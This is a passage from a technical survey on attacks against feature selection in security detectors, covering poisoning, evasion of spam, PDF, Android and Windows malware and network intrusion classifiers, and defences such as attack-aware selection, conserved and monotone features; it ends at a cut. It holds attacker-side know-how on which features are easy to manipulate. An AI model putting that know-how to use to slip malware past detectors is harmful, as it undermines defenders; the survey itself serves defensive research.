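This shows that steering is possible under favourable conditions. The attacker could edit existing records, which most poisoners cannot do, and neighbouring wavelengths are so similar that the Lasso has many near-equivalent features to choose from. Anyone with clean test data would also notice the drop in fit, whereas an attacker preparing for evasion would want accuracy to stay high. Xiao and colleagues describe steering selection to prepare for evasion but do not test it, and there appears to be no published experiment that steers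 selection in an intrusion or malware detector and then evades it.

### Does the attacker need to see the training data?

In the PDF experiment, an attacker did about as much damage without the real training files as with them. The attacker with perfect knowledge used those files, and the one with limited knowledge used 300 other files from the same source.

In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) prove that an attacker who sees the training sample can be much more likely to change the selected features than one who doesn't. The data-aware attacker sees the sample before choosing the poison, while the data-oblivious attacker knows only the selection method and the distribution that the data come from. Both may add k rows of limited size, and an attack succeeds if it changes the set of features that the Lasso selects.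 For any k and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂, there is a problem with normally distributed data in which no oblivious attacker succeeds with probability above ε₁, but some aware attacker succeeds with probability at least ε₂.

The proof uses irrelevant features that happen to look useful in one sample, which makes them vulnerable: k poisoned rows are enough to get them selected. If each of 1,000 irrelevant features has a 0.3% chance of being vulnerable, about 95% of samples contain at least one vulnerable feature. An attacker who sees the sample can find it, but one who can't see the sample has to guess, and a guess is right 0.3% of the time. The limit on the size of each row stops the attacker from pushing every feature at once.

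In experiments on simulated data with 300 rows and 500,000 features, the oblivious attacker needed many more poisoned rows, consistent with the theorem. On two medical datasets, with fewer than 200 patients and thousands of genes each, even an attacker who saw half the data could not identify the most vulnerable feature. On images of digits, seeing a smaller share of the data was enough to help the attacker.

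The two studies are compatible because they differ in the data and in the attacker's aim. Xiao and colleagues had fewer features than training files, and their attacker wanted to do general damage, which doesn't depend on finding a chance pattern in one sample. Network detectors usually have far more flows than features, so they are closer to Xiao's case. Keeping the data private should protect selection most when there are many features and few examples.

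Deng and colleagues see their result as a new reason for privacy, for instance when several organisations train a model together using cryptography to hide their data from one another. They distinguish this from security through obscurity because the attacker may know everything except which examples were drawn.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, argue that hiding the dataset from an attacker adds little protection. They prove that if a method withstands an oblivious attacker, who cannot see the dataset, a designer can make it withstand an attacker who can, by collecting more data and running the method on a random part of it. This works because the attacker cannot predict which rows the method will use.

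The amount of extra data needed limits how useful this is in practice. The sample size they prove sufficient grows with the fourth power of the original sample size. For 300 rows, that is about 8 billion rows before other factors, though fewer may be enough. They also show that some tasks need substantially more data, and mention a later exception for data with infinitely many possible values. Secrecy can still be useful where examples are scarce.

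### Cleaning the data

Poisoned examples that do the most damage tend to be extreme, which makes them easy to spot. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, recreated Xiao and colleagues' attack using three public datasets of emails, credit applications and US congressional votes. They mixed two poisoned examples with 40 ordinary ones. Three of the four standard outlier detectors they tried rated the poisoned examples the most unusual every time.

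They then changed the attack so that each poisoned example had to stay close to a real one. Most of these examples no longer stood out, but they did less damage. On an artificial dataset of 50 points, a single poisoned point cut the Lasso's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8% without a filter. With a filter that the attacker knew about, accuracy stayed at about 94%.

The researchers acknowledge that a strict filter also discards genuine changes in the data. That is a serious drawback in security, where the first samples of a new malware family are outliers too. The artificial dataset had only two features, and the study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether filtering restores the original feature list. More recently, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reported that inconspicuous poisoned samples can get past defences for regression methods, which include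 the Lasso.

Defenders of network detectors can also check each feature separately for drift. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) poisoned individual flow features at rates from 0.0005% to 1% to plant a backdoor. The poisoned feature drifted clearly further from its baseline than the others, so a defender can use drift to choose which feature to inspect, provided that the baseline is clean. Packet rates needed much more poison than durations and gaps between packets. Flow duration and the total gap between forward packets were also easy to exploit in the evasion tests of Zhang, Han and colleagues.

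### Trusted examples and repeated selection

A small set of trusted examples can limit the damage without any filter. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) argues that Xiao and colleagues' results are too pessimistic because Xiao's team kept the penalty strength λ fixed regardless of the amount of poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tuned λ on 500 to 1,000 trusted images while poisoning up to 35% of 5,000 training images. The best λ rose with the amount of poison, and errors increased only moderately, whereas a λ chosen on clean data left the model very vulnerable.

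The selected features were harder to protect. The clean and poisoned feature lists still became less similar, as measured by Kuncheva's index, as the poison increased, even though the attack did not target the selection. Stronger penalties kept the lists more similar, and at high strength the squared penalty did this better than the Lasso penalty. But the tuning favoured low error over a consistent list. A detector can therefore recover most of its accuracy and still use different features, some of which may be easier to manipulate.

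Stability selection, which repeats feature selection on many subsamples, offers some protection if little of the data is poisoned. In *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness*, Werner (2021) proposes discarding the models that fit their own subsamples worst, because those subsamples probably contain the most corrupted data, and choosing features based on how often the remaining models select them. Werner also finds that keeping a fixed number of the most often selected features is generally more robust than keeping all those above a threshold.

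With three poisoned files among 300, about one in eight random halves contains none of them, so about a dozen of 100 random halves would be clean. With 15 poisoned files among 315, the chance of a clean half is about 1 in 44,000. Werner likewise recommends trimming for data with little contamination, and in simulations even a very small share of corrupted values could badly distort the selection. The tests used simulated data, and a deliberate attacker could try to choose poison that the models fit well, so that trimming would keep the poisoned files.

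## How can features be selected with the attacker in mind?

A designer can simulate the attacker during feature selection and weigh the attacker's effort alongside accuracy. Zhang and colleagues built a wrapper that does this. Their spam filters were harder to evade than filters using the same number of words chosen by ordinary selection, and about as good on unaltered mail. The gain on PDF malware was less certain. The method also needs a great deal of computing, so other researchers have looked for methods that need less.

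### A score with two terms

The wrapper looks for the set θ of m features that

maximises G(θ) + λS(θ)

G is the performance, for example the accuracy, of a detector trained on those features when no one is trying to evade it. S is how hard the detector is to evade, measured as the smallest change that gets a malicious item past it, averaged over malicious items. The constant λ sets how much S counts, and with λ = 0 the method is an ordinary wrapper.

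Forward selection builds the set one feature at a time:

1. Add each unused feature in turn to the current set, as a trial.
2. For each trial set, train the detector on four-fifths of the training data, measure its accuracy on the remaining fifth, and simulate attacks with the malicious items there. Repeat this for every fifth and average the results to get G and S.
3. Divide λ by the largest S of any trial set.
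4. Keep the feature whose trial set has the highest total, and start again until the set has m features.

Backward elimination runs the same loop in reverse, dropping the feature whose removal leaves the highest-scoring set.

The third step rescales the security term because G and S have different units. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, while hardness might be a number of words and tends to change with the size of the set. After rescaling, the security term equals λ for the trial set that is hardest to evade and is proportionally smaller for the others.

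Suppose λ is 0.5 and the next feature in a spam filter will be one of two words. With the first, the filter is 96% accurate and a spammer has to change 4 words on average. With the second, it is 95% accurate and the spammer has to change 5. The rescaled λ is 0.5/5 = 0.1, so the totals are 0.96 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.36 and 0.95 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.45. This wrapper therefore picks the second word, whereas an ordinary wrapper would pick the first.

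At λ = 0.5, one percentage point of accuracy counts as much as 2% of the largest hardness. Once a set has a hundred features, adding one more should change the hardness only slightly, so accuracy should matter more than this weighting suggests.

Zhang and colleagues tried λ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the spam filter. They decided in advance to accept a loss of at most one percentage point of recall on unaltered mail, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%, and chose the largest λ within that limit.

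### Measuring hardness for every candidate

To calculate S, the program has to find the smallest change that gets each malicious item past the detector, and repeat this for every trial set. For a linear detector, a formula gives the answer. For a detector with a curved boundary, Zhang and colleagues use a search that follows the slope of the score until the item passes as benign, then moves it back towards the original for as long as it still passes. The search can get stuck where the score is flat, so they run it from two starting points and keep the result closer to the original. It can still miss the smallest change, and S then overstates how hard the detector is to evade.

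The search needs a score that changes smoothly, which rules out decision trees, and Zhang and colleagues leave these to future work. This is a serious gap for network detection, where tree ensembles are the usual choice. Kantchelian and colleagues' exact search for trees could fill it, but the search would have to run for every malicious item in every trial set. Zhang and colleagues had also hoped to avoid simulation by using weight evenness, but they found it almost uncorrelated with hardness.

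### Results on spam and PDF files

The spam experiment used the TREC 2007 corpus, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. The candidate features were the 500 words with the highest information gain in the first 5,000 emails. The PDF experiment used 114 keyword counts from what is probably the same collection that Xiao and colleagues poisoned. (Zhang and colleagues give 5,591 legitimate files and Xiao and colleagues 5,951, so one of them probably swapped two digits.) In both experiments, the researchers ran the wrapper with and without the security term and compared detectors of equal size:

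| | Spam | PDF malware |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | linear SVM | SVM with a curved boundary |
| Search | forward selection | backward elimination |
| λ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Repeats | 5 | 10 |
| Training / test items per repeat | 2,500 / 2,500 | 500 / 500 |
| Set sizes compared | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 23, 46, 68, 91 |
| Attacker may | add or remove up to 20 words | add up to 50 keywords |
| Recall on unaltered items | no significant difference | no significant loss |
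| Recall when the attacker knows the detector | significantly higher in every comparison | higher in most cases, but significantly so in only a few |
| Recall when the attacker has a substitute | significantly higher in every comparison | significantly higher for 23, 46 and 68 features once the attacker could add more than three keywords |

"Significant" means significant at the 95% level in a t-test, and all recall figures are at a false positive rate of 1%. The PDF results varied more between runs, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the smaller training sets and the curved boundary. The lack of a clear gain at 91 keywords is unsurprising, because any two sets of 91 chosen from 114 share at least 68 keywords.

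The spam result is solid but limited. Attack-aware selection made recall fall more slowly as the spammer changed more words, but 20 changes were still enough to get almost any message through. The method also considered only words that had passed an accuracy-based filter, which had already discarded more than 19,500 others, perhaps including the rare variants that Li and Vorobeychik warn about.

In the PDF experiment, the wrapper mainly selected keywords that were more common in malicious files, because this attacker can only add keywords. Suppose one keyword appears three times in a typical malicious file and never in a legitimate one, while another appears three times in a typical legitimate file and never in a malicious one. Both separate the classes equally well, but the attacker can add three copies of the second keyword and cannot remove the first.

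### The computing cost

To choose 100 of 500 words, forward selection tests 500 sets in the first round, 499 in the second and so on down to 401, or 45,050 in total. With five-fold cross-validation, that requires 225,250 training runs. Zhang and colleagues also tuned the SVM's penalty, trying 21 values with another five-fold cross-validation inside each run. If they repeated the tuning for every trial set, the total is about 24 million training runs.

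Adding the security term to a wrapper doesn't change the number of training runs, but it requires simulated attacks. A training set of 2,500 emails contains about 1,250 spam messages, and the program attacks each one once for every trial set, for about 56 million attacks in total. An attack on a linear filter takes very little computing because the program just changes words in order of their weight, but an attack on a curved boundary needs its own search.

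Zhang and colleagues reply that feature selection usually happens offline, where running time may not be critical. It matters more to a team that repeats the selection whenever new malware arrives. Running time also explains the preliminary cut to 500 words, since choosing 100 from the original 20,000 or so would have meant testing about two million sets.

### Merging features that can replace each other

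The security term does not protect against substitution. If a filter already checks for "money", adding "cash" does not raise the number of changes needed to disguise a message that contains only "money", so the security term does not lead the wrapper to select "cash".

The simpler of Li and Vorobeychik's two remedies replaces each group of interchangeable features with a single feature that records either whether any member is present or their total count. The filter that scored 2 × money − 1 then scores 2 × (money or cash) − 1, so swapping one word for the other doesn't change the score. Strictly speaking, this transforms features instead of selecting them, but it shortens the list without leaving out the substitutes.

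On the Enron emails, merging often did significantly better than two earlier methods designed for adversaries. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, although even an ordinary SVM had a fairly low error rate there.

Bad groupings could be one reason. If words within two letter changes of each other go in the same group, "cash" belongs with "mast" and "mast" with "most", but "cash" and "most" differ by three letters. The designer has to break such chains somewhere or merge "cash", a sign of spam, with "most", a very common word. Merging also works only for substitutes the designer thought of.

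### A game against many attackers

Li and Vorobeychik's other remedy treats detection as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer moves first by choosing the weights w of a linear detector and the attackers then respond. Each malicious item in the training data represents an attacker who would ideally send exactly that item. The attackers respond as in Li and Vorobeychik's feature-reduction experiments, with the same kinds of limit on queries and cost.

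The designer picks the weights that

minimise α × (loss on benign items) + (1 − α) × (loss on malicious items after the attackers respond) + γ‖w‖₁

α balances false alarms against missed attacks. The last term, the Lasso's penalty, removes features. Since the malicious items have already changed in response to w, removing a feature that attackers would exploit raises the second term. The program thus selects features and accounts for evasion together.

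The exact problem is far too large to solve, because there are many attackers and each has a vast number of possible responses. Li and Vorobeychik group the attackers into 100 clusters and represent each cluster by its average item. They start with a few random responses and find the best detector against them. They then simulate how the attackers would respond to that detector, add those responses to the list, and solve the problem again, repeating until no new responses appear. The final solution may be only locally optimal.

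On the Enron, Ling-spam and internet advertisement data, this model had much lower error than the ordinary SVM and the earlier game models in every comparison, against both a weaker attacker (5 queries and a cost budget of 5) and a stronger one (10 queries and a cost budget of 20). The best detector used more features as the attackers' query budget grew, which agrees with the dual-norm formula for sparse attackers.

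The clusters are a rough approximation. If a word appears in 30% of the messages in a cluster, its value in the average message is 0.3, which no real message can have. Still, error was close to its lowest with only 80 to 100 clusters. A bigger limitation is that the test attackers seem to use the same search method as the attackers the detector trained against.

### Filters that allow for attack

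Filters avoid most of this computing. A popular one is mRMR, short for minimum redundancy and maximum relevance. It adds features one at a time and scores each candidate Fᵢ as

I(Fᵢ; Y) − (1/|A|) Σ I(Fᵢ; Fⱼ), summed over the features Fⱼ already in the selected set A

where I is mutual information and Y is the label. The score is what the feature reveals about the label minus its average overlap with the features already chosen. A feature with 0.28 bits of relevance and overlaps of 0.20 and 0.10 scores 0.28 − 0.15 = 0.13. One with only 0.20 bits of relevance but overlaps of 0.02 and 0.04 scores 0.17 and goes in first.

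Wu and Li (2018) added robustness to this score in *Adversarial mRMR against Evasion Attacks*. They compared their filter with plain mRMR, an ordinary wrapper and Zhang and colleagues' wrapper on spam and PDF malware, with attackers who knew the detector completely. Their filter did better under attack, ran faster and had comparable accuracy. Huang, Wu and Li (2023) continued this work in *Research on filter-based adversarial feature selection against evasion attacks*.

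*Data poisoning against information-theoretic feature selection* (Liu and Ditzler, 2021) measures robustness as the distance from a malicious item to its M nearest benign neighbours, where the user sets M. This in effect assumes that the attacker imitates existing benign items. Copying a benign item that the detector passes always works, so the distance to the nearest such item is an upper limit on the smallest change needed, and the real attacker may need far less. For example, a spam message might differ from the closest legitimate email in 12 words, but if the detector gives two of them most of the weight, changing those two may be enough.

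An attacker who can only add things may be unable to reach the nearest benign item, in which case the distance to it is a poor measure of the actual effort. The overlap penalty is also a concern, because it removes "cash" from the list when "money" is already on it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a different filter for cases where attackers can only increase feature values. It would favour features with low values in benign items, as their wrapper in effect did on the PDF files, and would need no training or simulated attacks.

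All these methods deal with evasion. Meymani and Razavi-Far observe that research on adversary-aware selection has concentrated on this problem. A filter that resists evasion can still be vulnerable to poisoning. Liu and Ditzler designed poisoned data to mislead filters based on mutual information, and in experiments on 16 datasets the attack transferred among seven such filters, including mRMR.

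### Choosing the detector at random

Another approach trains many detectors on different feature sets and picks a few at random for each decision, so that an attacker can't be sure which ones to fool. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection* (2024) uses forward selection with Zhang and colleagues' score, G + λS, to add features one at a time, and trains an SVM on the set after each addition. For every item, an odd number of these SVMs, chosen at random, take a majority vote. On spam, malware and handwritten digits, the ensemble resisted evasion better without losing accuracy. But each set contains the previous one, so the features selected first are in nearly every SVM, and an attacker who changes them affects nearly every vote.

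The most recent proposal appeared in June 2026. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, start from a detector that is already trained and give each feature j three scores:

importance(j) = accuracy lost when feature j is shuffled ÷ the sum of these losses over all features

resistance(j) = 1 − (change in accuracy when feature j gets small random noise ÷ the sum of these changes over all features)

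resilience(j) = importance(j) + resistance(j)

They then make feature sets of increasing size from the top of these rankings. Half of the sets come from the resilience ranking, a quarter from importance and a quarter from resistance. They train a separate detector on each set, with added noise. About a third of the detectors judge any given item by adding up their probabilities.

The test data are artificial. They consist of 600 rows with ten random features on different scales, and the label depends on whether a row lies further from the origin than the median row. The attacker can submit items and see only the verdicts. The researchers compared the ensemble with an ordinary SVM, and with versions of itself that lacked one component:

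| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Attacks that succeed | Cases needing more queries than the SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 94.2% | 100% | – |
| Full ensemble | 96.5% | 32.5% | 78.1% |
| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% | 61.4% |
| Without random choice of detectors | 96.5% | 35.6% | 65.5% |
| Without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% | 68.3% |

Leaving out feature selection raised the attackers' success rate by 19 points, the largest effect of the three components. The other two each account for 3 to 4 points, and chance alone could produce these smaller gaps if the attack covered all 300 rows of one class. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that artificial data may not reflect real applications and that they have not compared the ensemble with other robust designs.

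### Can a useless feature score well?

The resilience score, a simple sum of importance and resistance, can rank a useless feature too high. A feature counts as resistant if noise in it barely changes the detector's accuracy, which is true of any feature the detector ignores. Such a feature has an importance of 0 and a resistance of 1, so its resilience is 1. This is always the average score, because the importances add up to 1 and the resistances of d features add up to d − 1. Unless every feature scores 1, at least one must score below the useless one.

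An invented detector with four features shows the effect:

| Feature | Importance | Resistance | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet rate | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.35 |
| Longest gap | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Reply size | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| A column the detector ignores | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Adding the two scores ranks the ignored column second, so a designer who keeps two features would choose it over the longest gap and the reply size. It ranks first by resistance alone, which is the ranking used for a quarter of the sets. Multiplying the scores ranks it last, and dropping unimportant features before scoring the rest would remove it.

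The flaw did little visible harm in the experiment, where the full ensemble was 96.5% accurate on unaltered data. A detector trained on useless features gives probabilities near 50%, so the ensemble's result depends mostly on the detectors trained on useful ones. A single feature set chosen with the same score would not have that protection. Robusta also averages usefulness and robustness scores, but it trains a classifier after adding each feature, which can show when a feature does not help.

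Zhang and colleagues' sum is less exposed to this problem because S describes a whole detector, so adding a column that the detector ignores changes neither G nor S. The sum can still favour a poor detector if some feature sets leave the attacker with nothing to change. For example, a detector that reads only useless, unchangeable features and flags everything has 50% accuracy on balanced data, and its hardness is the maximum the designer allows because no attack can succeed. With λ = 0.9 it scores 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, while a detector with 95% accuracy and 40% of the maximum hardness scores 0.95 + 0.36 = 1.31. With λ = 0.5 the order reverses, to 1.0 against 1.15. The rule of accepting at most a one-point loss of recall on unaltered data would not exclude the first detector, which has perfect recall, unless the designer also fixes the false positive rate, as Zhang and colleagues do.

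### A set tuned to one attacker

A feature set selected in this way suits the simulated attacker, and a different attacker can require a different set. In the invented detector with four strong and twelve weak features, the weak ones hinder a sparse attacker and help a dense one. If they barely change accuracy, G + λS favours all 16 features when the simulated attacker is sparse and only the four strong ones when it is dense.

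The experiments mostly don't test this risk. Zhang and colleagues measured how hard a detector was to evade by the number of words an attacker had to change or keywords it had to add, then tested the detectors against attackers limited by the same counts. The attacker that used a substitute classifier knew less about the detector but had the same aims and abilities. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues used only one attack method, which locates the detector's decision boundary through repeated queries and works best when the detector answers consistently. Some of their ensemble's advantage may come from disrupting that search. An attacker could try to get around this by submitting each item several times and using the most common verdict.

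*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that other randomised ensembles, built with existing methods, were more vulnerable than the methods' inventors had first claimed.

In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) made the widest comparison in security, running 15 attacks and 8 defences on 12 detectors with five datasets of network traffic, malware and spam. Combining several models did not guarantee more robustness, and attackers who adapted to a simple ensemble defence defeated it easily. They also note that ordinary adversarial training usually suits one type of attack and can make a detector more vulnerable to others. Their own defence, which trains on a mixture of attacks weighted by an automatic search, held up better.

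The study did not vary the features, so it is indirect evidence about feature selection, but a designer could use the same idea. The program would calculate hardness against several simulated attackers, rescale each result, and use the lowest as S. The number of training runs would stay the same, but the number of simulated attacks would grow with the number of attackers.

Even a mixture of simulated attackers starts from malicious items that the designer already has. Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a stand-in for new ones, and included attack families missing from the training data only as a check. The check showed that the altered attacks were not a valid stand-in. The two neural networks did even worse on unseen families than the tree models, catching on average only 26% and 23% of the flows. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the gap between results on altered attacks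 and on unseen families ranged from 16 to 68 points across the four detectors.

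## Does it help to keep only features that are hard to change?

Without simulating attacks, a designer can use knowledge of the traffic or file format to identify features that attackers can easily change, and drop them before training. This has worked well against the attacks that researchers have tried. But few features are impossible for an attacker to change, and detectors that use only hard-to-change features usually do worse on ordinary data.

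### From packets to numbers and back

The detector takes in a row of numbers, a point in what researchers call the feature space, but the attacker works with real packets or files, in the problem space. A change to those numbers therefore matters only if some working attack produces it.

In the flow from the first section, the client sends packets at 0.0, 0.2 and 5.2 seconds, so the longest gap between forward packets is 5.0 seconds and the mean gap is 2.6. Suppose a simulated attack shows that the detector would pass this flow if the longest gap were 2.5 seconds and every other number stayed the same. No traffic can produce that combination, because the longest gap cannot be shorter than the mean gap. The client can get a longest gap of 2.5 seconds by sending an extra packet halfway through the pause, but this also cuts the mean gap to 1.7 seconds and raises the rate from 0.94 to at least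 1.13 packets per second. The detector may well flag the changed flow.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write this as

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here z is the real object, φ is the program that extracts its features, x is the original row, and T is the series of real changes the attacker makes. δ is the change the attacker wanted, and η is the unintended change in other features, which they call side-effect features. In the example, δ is the cut in the longest gap, and η includes the shorter mean gap and the higher rate. Side effects can push the score in either direction, and attackers usually can't calculate them in advance.

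An attacker's real changes to an object have to satisfy four constraints. The attacker must be able to make them, the attack must still work, the object must look plausible to a person, and the changes must survive any cleaning before detection. The Android attack by Grosse and colleagues, which added entries to an app's manifest, is weak on the last constraint because a defender can detect permissions that the app never uses. Vitorino and colleagues' attack keeps each number in a plausible range, which is a looser requirement than the four constraints together.

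Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that these constraints put on the features. So if a detector flags an attack using only features that no working version of the attack can alter, the attacker cannot evade it. The converse fails because a row of feature values that evades the detector may not correspond to any real object. The theorem gives designers a sound reason to prefer hard-to-change features, provided they are right about what attackers can alter.

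### Scoring flow features

For network flows, elShehaby and Matrawy give each feature a score from 0 (very hard to change) to 1. It is the fifth root of the product of five ratings:

- 0 for protocols, addresses, ports and similar fields, which the attacker cannot change without breaking the connection or the attack, and 1 otherwise.
- 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature, rising to 1 for features with more than 255 possible values.
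- 0.5 + 0.5/2ᶜ, where c is the number of other features strongly correlated with this one.
- 0 for server-side features that the client cannot influence, 0.5 for those it can influence only through several of its own features, and 1 otherwise.
- 0.5 for features that depend on the whole flow, such as means, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the longest forward gap is strongly correlated with three other features. Its third rating is then 0.56 and the others are 1, so it scores 0.89. The mean forward gap, with the same correlations, scores 0.78 because its last rating is 0.5. The destination port scores 0. The researchers call a feature highly changeable if it scores at least 0.87, the fifth root of 0.5, so correlations alone can never take a feature out of that class.

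They trained four kinds of detector on UNSW-NB15 and a corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, first with all the features and then with only those that scored 0. F1 fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. They also tested real packets from malware captures, padding them with random bytes. Before selection, the padding got 39% of UDP attempts past an SVM and 38% past a convolutional network, while a random forest and a simpler neural network already resisted it. After selection, every attempt failed, as it had to, because padding does not change any feature that the reduced detectors use. The test confirms that the score identifies features affected by padding, but it provides little evidence about other attacks.

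The score also assumes that the attacker is the client. A botnet operator often runs the server that infected machines report to, so the operator can change the server's replies too. Even an ordinary client can get a larger reply from a web server by asking for a different page. The score's estimate of the client's influence is based partly on correlations in recorded traffic, so it can leave out influence that recorded attackers never used.

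These datasets can't show whether hard-to-change features are weak signals. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also reports near-perfect F1 with as few as 30 features, which suggests that many different subsets do well on such data. Hard-to-change features can also be predictive for the wrong reason. elShehaby and Matrawy replaced destination addresses with their geographical regions to reduce this risk, but in a staged dataset even the region may reveal whether a flow is going to the target organisation. Atif and Ali's detector worked on a second network only after they removed several features that a client can hardly change, including the server's TCP flags.

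For detectors already in use, elShehaby and Matrawy tried replacing the changeable features with a fixed neutral value instead of retraining. On UNSW-NB15, this cut the success rates of two simulated attacks from 20% and 60% to zero, while adversarial training left them at 0.8% and 3.9%. On the malware captures, however, it cut an SVM's recall from 99.7% to 31% because the SVM relied on the replaced features. Adjusting the model's thresholds and class weights afterwards recovered much of the loss.

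### What a malicious PDF cannot do without

Some properties of a malicious file are part of how the attack works. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, call a feature *conserved* if an attacker cannot change it on its own without disabling the attack. They studied PDF detectors with yes-or-no features. Two of these, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, record which paths occur in a file's internal tree of objects. The path /OpenAction/JS, for example, leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file. A third, based on the earlier detector PDFRate, records 135 properties of the content and metadata.

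To find the conserved paths, they used a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a file does:

1. Delete the objects on one path from a malicious file and run it. If it still behaves maliciously, the path is not conserved.
2. Otherwise, replace those objects with a benign one and run the file again. The path is conserved for this file only if the malicious behaviour disappears both times.
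3. Combine the results for many files, dropping any path that is not conserved at least three times as often as it is.

Keeping only conserved features left 8 of SL2013's 6,087. Tong and colleagues translated these into 7 of Hidost's 961 features and 4 of the 135 in the PDFRate version. Ordinary selection does not pick the same features. When a Lasso-style penalty cut a linear SVM to eight features, only three were conserved, and the SVM resisted attacks poorly. The penalty included all eight conserved features only when it kept 510 features.

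Their main attack, EvadeML, searches automatically for a combination of inserted, deleted and swapped objects that gets a file past the detector, and uses the sandbox to check that the malware still works. Under this attack, SL2013 caught only 16 of 100 malicious files with its full feature set, while a detector using just the eight conserved features caught all 100. On unaltered files, though, that detector missed 11% of the malware when set to flag 4% of benign files, a false alarm rate too high for practical use.

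Conserved features turned out to be more useful as a constraint on training. The researchers kept every feature and retrained each detector repeatedly on rows altered by a simulated attacker, once with all features open to change and once with the conserved ones fixed. For comparison, they also retrained on real files that EvadeML had altered. The table gives the share of the 100 files that the detector still caught under EvadeML:

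| Detector | Original | Retrained, any feature may change | Retrained, conserved features fixed | Retrained on real altered files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

A likely reason is that an unrestricted attacker can delete the malicious script from a row. The row then describes a harmless file, but the training program still labels it malicious, so the detector learns from mislabeled examples. Keeping the conserved features fixed also improved detection on unaltered files, which fits this explanation.

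The choice of protected features can matter a lot. When Tong and colleagues held fixed only the JavaScript-related features, which an expert might have picked by hand, SL2013 caught all 100 altered files but Hidost caught only 53.

### Detectors that additions cannot fool

Malware authors can often leave the malicious part unchanged and add harmless material around it. Pierazzi and colleagues did this with Android malware, copying working code from benign apps. Their program took only minutes per app to get malware past a well-known linear detector. It also defeated a version with more even weights, so spreading the weights more evenly gives little protection when a program makes the changes.

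Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, doubt that a detector of Windows malware can rely on hard-to-change features alone, because an attacker can alter almost any feature at least partly by adding useless material. Their alternative is to use features that the attacker can only increase. Suppose an attacker can turn program P into P′, and that every feature of P′ is then at least as large as in P. If the detector's score f never falls when a feature rises, then

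f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P))

and a program that the detector flagged stays flagged, however many changes the attacker makes. A detector of this kind is called *monotone*.

Keeping only features that an attacker can't lower by adding content would rule out many common ones. Adding strings to a program can only raise its number of readable strings, but it can lower the proportion of a particular letter. If 200 of 1,000 characters are "e", adding 1,000 characters without an "e" cuts the share from 20% to 10%. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes proportions like this.

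Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every robust detector can be written as a monotone detector on transformed features. The transformed feature can simply be the robust detector's own verdict, so the result doesn't help a designer find a good detector.

They chose 40 features by hand, such as the number of sections in the program file, the number of functions it imports and signs that someone has removed its digital signature. They trained each model on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 legitimate programs, then ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs that it had caught. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) on unaltered programs and the share of the 200 that no attack got past the detector:

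| Model | AUC, EMBER | AUC, 40 features | Resisted, EMBER | Resisted, 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 91.6% | 89.9% | 82.0% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 94.6% | 81.0% | 98.5% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 83.7% | 0% | 93.5% |
| Boosted trees | 97.5% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 76.2% | 73.5% | 100% |

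The change is largest for k-nearest neighbours, which labels a program by the most similar training examples. The attacks got all 200 programs past it with the EMBER features, but only 13 with the 40 features. The monotone models were no safer than the others on EMBER, because an attacker can lower the values of some EMBER features.

With the 40 features, making boosted trees monotone to get the guarantee lowers their AUC from 92.3% to 76.2%. A monotone detector cannot treat anything in a program as evidence that it is legitimate. If legitimate programs tend to import more functions than malware does, the detector has to ignore that difference, since attackers could add imports to look legitimate. The random forest lacks the guarantee, but it loses only 1.6 points of AUC compared with EMBER and resisted attacks 98.5% of the time. A test on 200 programs can't distinguish perfect resistance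 from a failure rate of about 1%.

The comparison also changes two things, since the 40 features are both harder to manipulate and far fewer than EMBER's thousands. A second experiment is closer to ordinary feature selection. Using 1,033 altered programs, the researchers kept only the EMBER features that the alterations never lowered. A random forest trained on these features had an AUC of 95.2% and resisted every attack, while adversarial training gave an AUC of 97.6% and resisted about 95% of the time. However, the altered programs and the test attacks seem to come from the same software package, so other attacks might succeed more often.

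Gimenez and colleagues assume that the attacker, like many criminals who rent malware, lacks the program's source code. The malware's developer could remove imported functions and rebuild the program, so the same feature can be hard for one attacker to lower and easy for another.

### One low-cost feature among the hard ones

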